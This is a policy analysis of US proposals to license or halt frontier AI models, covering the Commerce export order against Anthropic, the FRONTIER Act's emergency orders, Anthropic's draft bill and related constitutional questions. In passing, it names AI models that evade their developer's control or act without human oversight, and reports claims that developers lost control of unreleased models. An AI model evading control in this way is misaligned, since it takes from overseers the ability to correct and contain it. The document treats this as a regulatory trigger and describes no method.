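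Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as effectively as a foreign one, yet the order did not bar Americans from using either model. They lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship. If Anthropic becomes able to identify Americans reliably, a similar order would leave a jailbroken model available to American citizens in the country.

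The order worked within hours because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It could not have recalled published weights, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that export restrictions have so far not covered models with published weights. Commerce has therefore used its strongest tool on the kind of model developers can most easily monitor and fix.

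Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block a model when outside assessment finds that it presents "unacceptable risks". He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated the proposal but complained that Commerce's process was not "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar complaint in July about governing through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

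### The September accord

On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee are to oversee the results. Trump called this "self-policing". The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

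A voluntary agreement cannot amend the Export Control Reform Act. The law firm's summary lists only commitments by the companies and mentions no change in how Commerce will use the Act. A developer could pass its audit, release a model and still receive an is-informed letter the same week, with no more right to an explanation than Anthropic had in June.

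## Bills to let the government license or block frontier models

Few of the proposals before Congress would create a true licence. Most would let developers release models without permission but give the government the power to stop a dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, while a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would give it to a federal judge.

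### The proposals compared

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft of a licensing law as a model for Congress, which never took it up. The draft would have created an agency to issue permits for developing and deploying the models that caused the most concern. In an emergency, the agency could have halted AI development in general.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for mandatory testing by the Energy Department. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports that the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and that developers who didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer would have to give the testers what they asked for before deploying a model, but the model would not have to pass the tests.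 The bill therefore doesn't formally require a licence, but the department could keep asking for more material, so the developer would in effect need its approval.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 with a much looser trigger. The bill text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) covers any model that shows, "or could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Almost any capable general-purpose model would qualify. But the consequences for developers are fairly mild. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the developer would have to register the model and give the National Security Agency its weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. Warner has since introduced a second bill, with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, that proposes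 an AI Safety Board. It is titled the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, spent the late summer negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce send government auditors to test models and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Judges have long decided what counts as reasonable care, but usually after an accident, whereas the Secretary would decide before any injury had occurred.

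| | What triggers the power? | What may the government order? | Who decides? | For how long? | Who reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Work on a model in a high-risk category | No work without a permit; a general halt in an emergency | A new agency | Permits last until revoked; emergency orders are temporary | Federal courts |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Training above 10^26 operations | Testing, and no deployment by developers who refuse it | Secretary of Energy | The programme ends after seven years unless renewed | Federal courts |
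| Warner's July bill (2026) | High performance at dangerous tasks | Registration and early access for the NSA | The NSA and a risk board | At least 21 days before release | Federal courts |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks (2026) | Lack of reasonable precautions, or an unsafe model | Proof of precautions, audits, perhaps a block on release | Secretary of Commerce, perhaps with a court | Unsettled | Federal courts |
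| FRONTIER Act (2026) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspension or restriction of a model | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | A federal court in Washington, once the order is final |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three causes | Suspension of a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | As the judge orders | Higher courts |

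Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence". According to a summary quoted by WLRN, the ban would cover systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Even under a ban, someone would have to decide when a model had reached that point, and some people would argue that several already have.

### What the FRONTIER Act means by "imminent"

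Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

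- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This excludes some serious harms. If a model gave fatally bad medical advice to sixty people in separate conversations, the Secretary could not use the emergency power, because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

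In another respect, the trigger is broader than it looks. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself need not be near. A model released today might create a material risk that somebody will use it to make a weapon in ten years, and that risk arguably exists already. Judges normally follow a statute's own definition, though a developer would argue that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". The sponsors could avoid that argument by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

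The Act also excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could cite a textbook under this clause but not a competitor's chatbot. That would have hurt Anthropic in June 2026, when its main defence was that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. Anthropic could have relied instead on the words "not publicly available" in the weapons clause, since anyone could use GPT-5.5. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would have to reconcile them without deferring to Commerce.

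### One order from start to finish

Suppose a company called Bexley sells access to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years it has earned more than $5 billion and spent over $10 billion on AI, so the FRONTIER Act requires it to hire a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor finds that the model, when running unattended, can break into the control systems of power grids and shut them down. The assessor must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

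The Secretary would normally have to warn Bexley and let it fix the problem first. In this case the Secretary decides there is no time, explains why in writing, and on 1 March serves a provisional order that takes effect at once. The order could restrict only some uses of the model, for example by suspending unattended use but leaving the ordinary chatbot online. It must describe the danger and state what would end the restriction.

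Bexley has ten days to request a hearing and does so on 3 March. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and upholds the order on 2 April. The provisional order would lapse a week later, so on 8 April the Secretary replaces it with a final order, backed by written findings, that runs for 90 days, until 7 July.

If the Secretary had not decided in time, the provisional order would have expired on 15 April, 45 days after it began, and the Secretary could not have issued another on the same facts. The developer is therefore freed if the Secretary does nothing, which would not happen under a licensing requirement. The FAA's emergency grounding orders, by comparison, have no fixed end date.

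Bexley can sue in the federal district court in Washington once the order becomes final, which is 38 days after Bexley loses part of its business. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Judges can often pause a government order when the challenger will probably win. Under the Act, this court could pause a final order only after determining that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is harder to show early in a case than a probable win.

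The Secretary may renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, and Bexley could challenge each one in court. Bexley could also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

If Bexley ignored the orders, it could be fined up to $10 million a day. The maximum would be $380 million for the 38 days under the provisional order and $900 million for the 90 days under the final order, or $1.28 billion in total. A company that earned just over $5 billion in three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would be more than twice its revenue for the same period. For a developer earning $50 billion a year, the fine would be only about 7 percent of revenue, and its executives might worry more about the Act's ten-year prison term for wilful violations.

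### Weak points in the procedure

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The FRONTIER Act does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules on suspending contractors, it means only enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the hearing provides little independent review.

A technical assessment is required only "if the Secretary has published methods" for judging the danger, and nothing in the section on emergency orders requires the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish them. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing test methods and forbidding final orders until they are published.

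Under the Act, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether this exception covers a developer who accepts that the section is valid but says the Secretary used it to retaliate for criticism. Judges might allow the claim anyway, because they are reluctant to read a statute as barring review of constitutional claims. If they didn't, a company in Anthropic's position could wait up to 45 days to be heard, longer than Anthropic waited for its first injunction against the blacklisting.

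A court might never review a provisional order that is withdrawn after 18 days, as the export order of June 2026 was. Bexley would still be much better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would have the Secretary's reasons, an end date and a list of conditions for getting its model back, and committees in Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it. It also covers modified versions of the model but does not bind strangers who have already downloaded a copy. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would help with models that run on a company's own servers, since WLRN reports that it would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

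### Closing off other powers

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another statute unless it expressly mentioned the Act. A developer could sue to stop any action that broke this rule.

Congress tried something similar with wiretapping in 1978, when it declared the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency bypass the 1978 Act. His lawyers later argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorized military force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress added that only an express authorization would count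 as an exception. The FRONTIER Act includes such a rule from the start, and a President who ignored it would be in the weakest of the three positions that Justice Jackson described in the steel seizure case.

The clause applies only to officials who act on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which leaves a large gap. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same grounds, or call a model dangerous but not catastrophically so, and use export controls as before. An official who alleged less danger would therefore have fewer rules to follow. The clause would probably not cover the Pentagon's supply-chain designations either, since the stated concern was whether the military could trust its supplier.

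This gap matters because Commerce has not given up its export theory. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when Commerce lifted the June controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Congress could extend the clause to any order that restricts Americans' access to a model because of what the model can do. Commerce would keep its ordinary export controls, but could no longer use them in a way that shut a model down in the United States.

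### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft became public in October 2026, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to lawmakers. Its casualty and damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. To stop a model, Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington.

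Under this draft, Bexley's model would stay online on 1 March while government lawyers went to court. They might get an order quickly. Judge Warren blocked the hydrogen bomb article the day after the government sued. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 created a similar procedure for strikes, which lets the government ask a judge to halt a strike for up to 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. The Eisenhower administration used it against a nationwide steel strike in October 1959, and the Supreme Court upheld the injunction on 7 November, less than three weeks after the government went to court.

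Going to a judge first has other advantages. The government would have to prove its case before the model went offline, and a President cannot dismiss a judge who refuses. The procedure also comes much closer to the safeguards that courts require when a licence restricts speech. But a judge with no technical training may accept officials' predictions, as Warren largely did. And if a developer were about to publish a dangerous model's weights, a one-day delay could make the case pointless.

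Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model for, say, seven days, after which the order would expire unless a judge extended it. The government could then act within hours, and a court would be involved within a week instead of after a month or more.

After the June order and the Pentagon's blacklisting, Anthropic has an interest in a weak blocking power. Its draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from independently halting a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The ban as described isn't limited to a particular kind of danger, so it would probably have outlawed the June order. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In June the company wrote that states should keep their full powers "absent a strong federal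 law", so the draft fits that position only if it counts as a strong law.

CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is weaker on auditing as well as emergency orders. It would have evaluators register with Commerce, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to hold a licence that the government could revoke if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe.

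### The case for broad wording

Supporters of broad powers argue that nobody can list the dangers of AI in advance. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent assessors like those in the FRONTIER Act, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" will not work. The Act takes this approach to assessments. Assessors propose their own tests and must judge whether a developer has reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. This standard is so open that two honest assessors could disagree about whether faster medical research is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, and the Act does not specify how to decide.

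Fathom also objects that the government would have too few tools before a catastrophe was imminent. A large developer can be fined $1 million a day for refusing to hire an assessor, withholding records or failing to report back. But if the assessor recommends a fix, the Act requires the developer only to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A bad opinion carries no fine by itself, and the Secretary's next step is an emergency order. The government would have some influence earlier, because it would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and could penalise developers who broke their own plans. Congress could also add a milder remedy than an emergency order, such as an order to make one specific repair within 60 days.

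The Act's computing threshold may also become outdated. The official in charge may raise it above 10^26 operations but may not lower it, even if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the power to raise thresholds as a way of covering the developers who create catastrophic risk, but this would work only if the risky models kept getting bigger.

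Congress might be too slow to correct such mistakes. Obernolte split an earlier, 269-page draft into 11 bills and sent them to different committees. The House Science Committee approved its bills in July, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress needs years to pass a first AI law, an agency can hardly depend on it for regular updates.

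Others want the government to have more power because they do not trust the companies. In September 2026, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. This is a good argument against leaving the standards to industry, but the letter does not address how to stop officials from misusing the standards against a company they dislike.

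### The case for narrow wording

The best evidence for wording these bills narrowly comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. On largely the same facts, Anthropic won under the statute that required an "adversary" and lost under the one that covered "any person". The narrower wording did not stop the Defense Secretary from trying to use the first statute, but it gave a judge a limit to enforce.

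Narrow rules also let companies and their customers plan. Five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to the administration in August 2026 that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave foreign buyers a reason to choose Chinese models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for a public, statutory framework. Warner's July bill defines a frontier model so loosely that it would provide little of this predictability.

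Supporters of broad powers can rightly reply that an official acting in bad faith can abuse a narrow statute too. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to punish a company could claim that its model helps people make biological weapons, and outsiders might be unable to check. Evidence requirements therefore matter as much as the condition that triggers the statute's powers. A false claim would be harder to sustain if career scientists first had to test the model by a published method.

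A statute can also combine broad and narrow wording. Congress could let an agency decide freely what to test and what developers must report, since a mistake there would delay a company and cost it money but leave its model on sale. Congress could then list the specific dangers that justify taking a model off the market. If a danger arose that nobody foresaw, the agency could add it to the list temporarily, and the addition would expire unless Congress approved it within a year. The FRONTIER Act already has some of this structure, though it has no way to add dangers.

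### Officials the President can dismiss

For most of the last century, Congress could protect a regulator from political pressure by limiting the President's power to dismiss its leaders. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, without accusing her of misconduct. The Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

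That ruling undermines any AI bill that relies on an independent commission. Congress could require members from both parties, as it did for the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, but this would do little to keep the commission independent if the President can remove members who disagree with him. In a 2025 order, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but an AI agency created in 2027 would have no such history.

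The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who is a member of the President's cabinet and therefore not independent. The Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security and have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice. The same office that sent Anthropic the June letter would therefore control the new emergency power.

Defenders of presidential control argue that voters can hold a President responsible for a disaster but have never heard of most commissioners. That argument is strongest for dangers that resemble military ones. It's weaker for a decision about a company that has criticised the President, because the President then has a motive to punish the company.

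Congress still has some ways to limit that influence. It can protect ordinary civil servants from being fired for political reasons and require their signed test results before the Secretary acts. It can also give judges the final decision and require the Secretary to explain publicly any order that goes against the scientists' findings.

### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury, because the fine was a punishment and the charge closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud.

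The Court still allows agencies to impose some fines without a jury. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), it let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces because Congress had created safety duties that did not exist in common law. A fine for releasing a frontier model without government testing looks more like the fines in *Atlas Roofing* than those in *Jarkesy*. But the majority in *Jarkesy* read the earlier case narrowly, so an agency that fined developers itself would risk having the fines struck down.

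Appeals courts disagreed about whether *Jarkesy* barred fines the FCC had imposed on the big mobile phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data. A company could refuse to pay, wait for the Justice Department to sue, and then get a jury. In 2025 the Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit held that this was enough to satisfy the right to a jury trial and upheld fines against Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's $57 million fine because the jury would come only after the agency had already found the company liable. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute.

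The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem because Commerce would not impose the fines. The Attorney General would have to sue, and Bexley could ask for a jury to decide whether it had broken the order. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the judge would then set the fine.

The jury could not consider whether a final order was justified, because the Act reserves that question for the separate lawsuit in Washington. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the wartime price control case. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat seller, could not defend himself by arguing that the price limit was invalid, because he could have challenged it earlier in a special court.

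Bexley might have no chance to challenge a provisional order. If the Secretary let the order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, no court could review whether it had been justified, except on constitutional grounds. The government could still seek a fine of up to $450 million from Bexley for ignoring it. A judge would probably find some way to hear Bexley's defence, since *Yakus* depended on the chance to challenge the rule somewhere. The sponsors could fix this by letting a court review any provisional order that the government tries to enforce with a fine.

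### Where the bills stand

No bill to license or block frontier models has become law. Any still pending will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, Saxena reports. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The original would have stopped states from imposing any new duties on developers in the areas it covers, even duties stricter than the federal ones.

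The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. A year later, its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Warner's two bills have not passed either. The Thune talks had stalled by late September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Anthropic's draft was still a private proposal in October.

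Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could become its chair. Her October framework is closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act is. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing a covered model. The framework would be a licensing system if a failed audit blocked a model's release.

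President Trump may veto any of these bills. In September he said that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, according to Business Standard, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.
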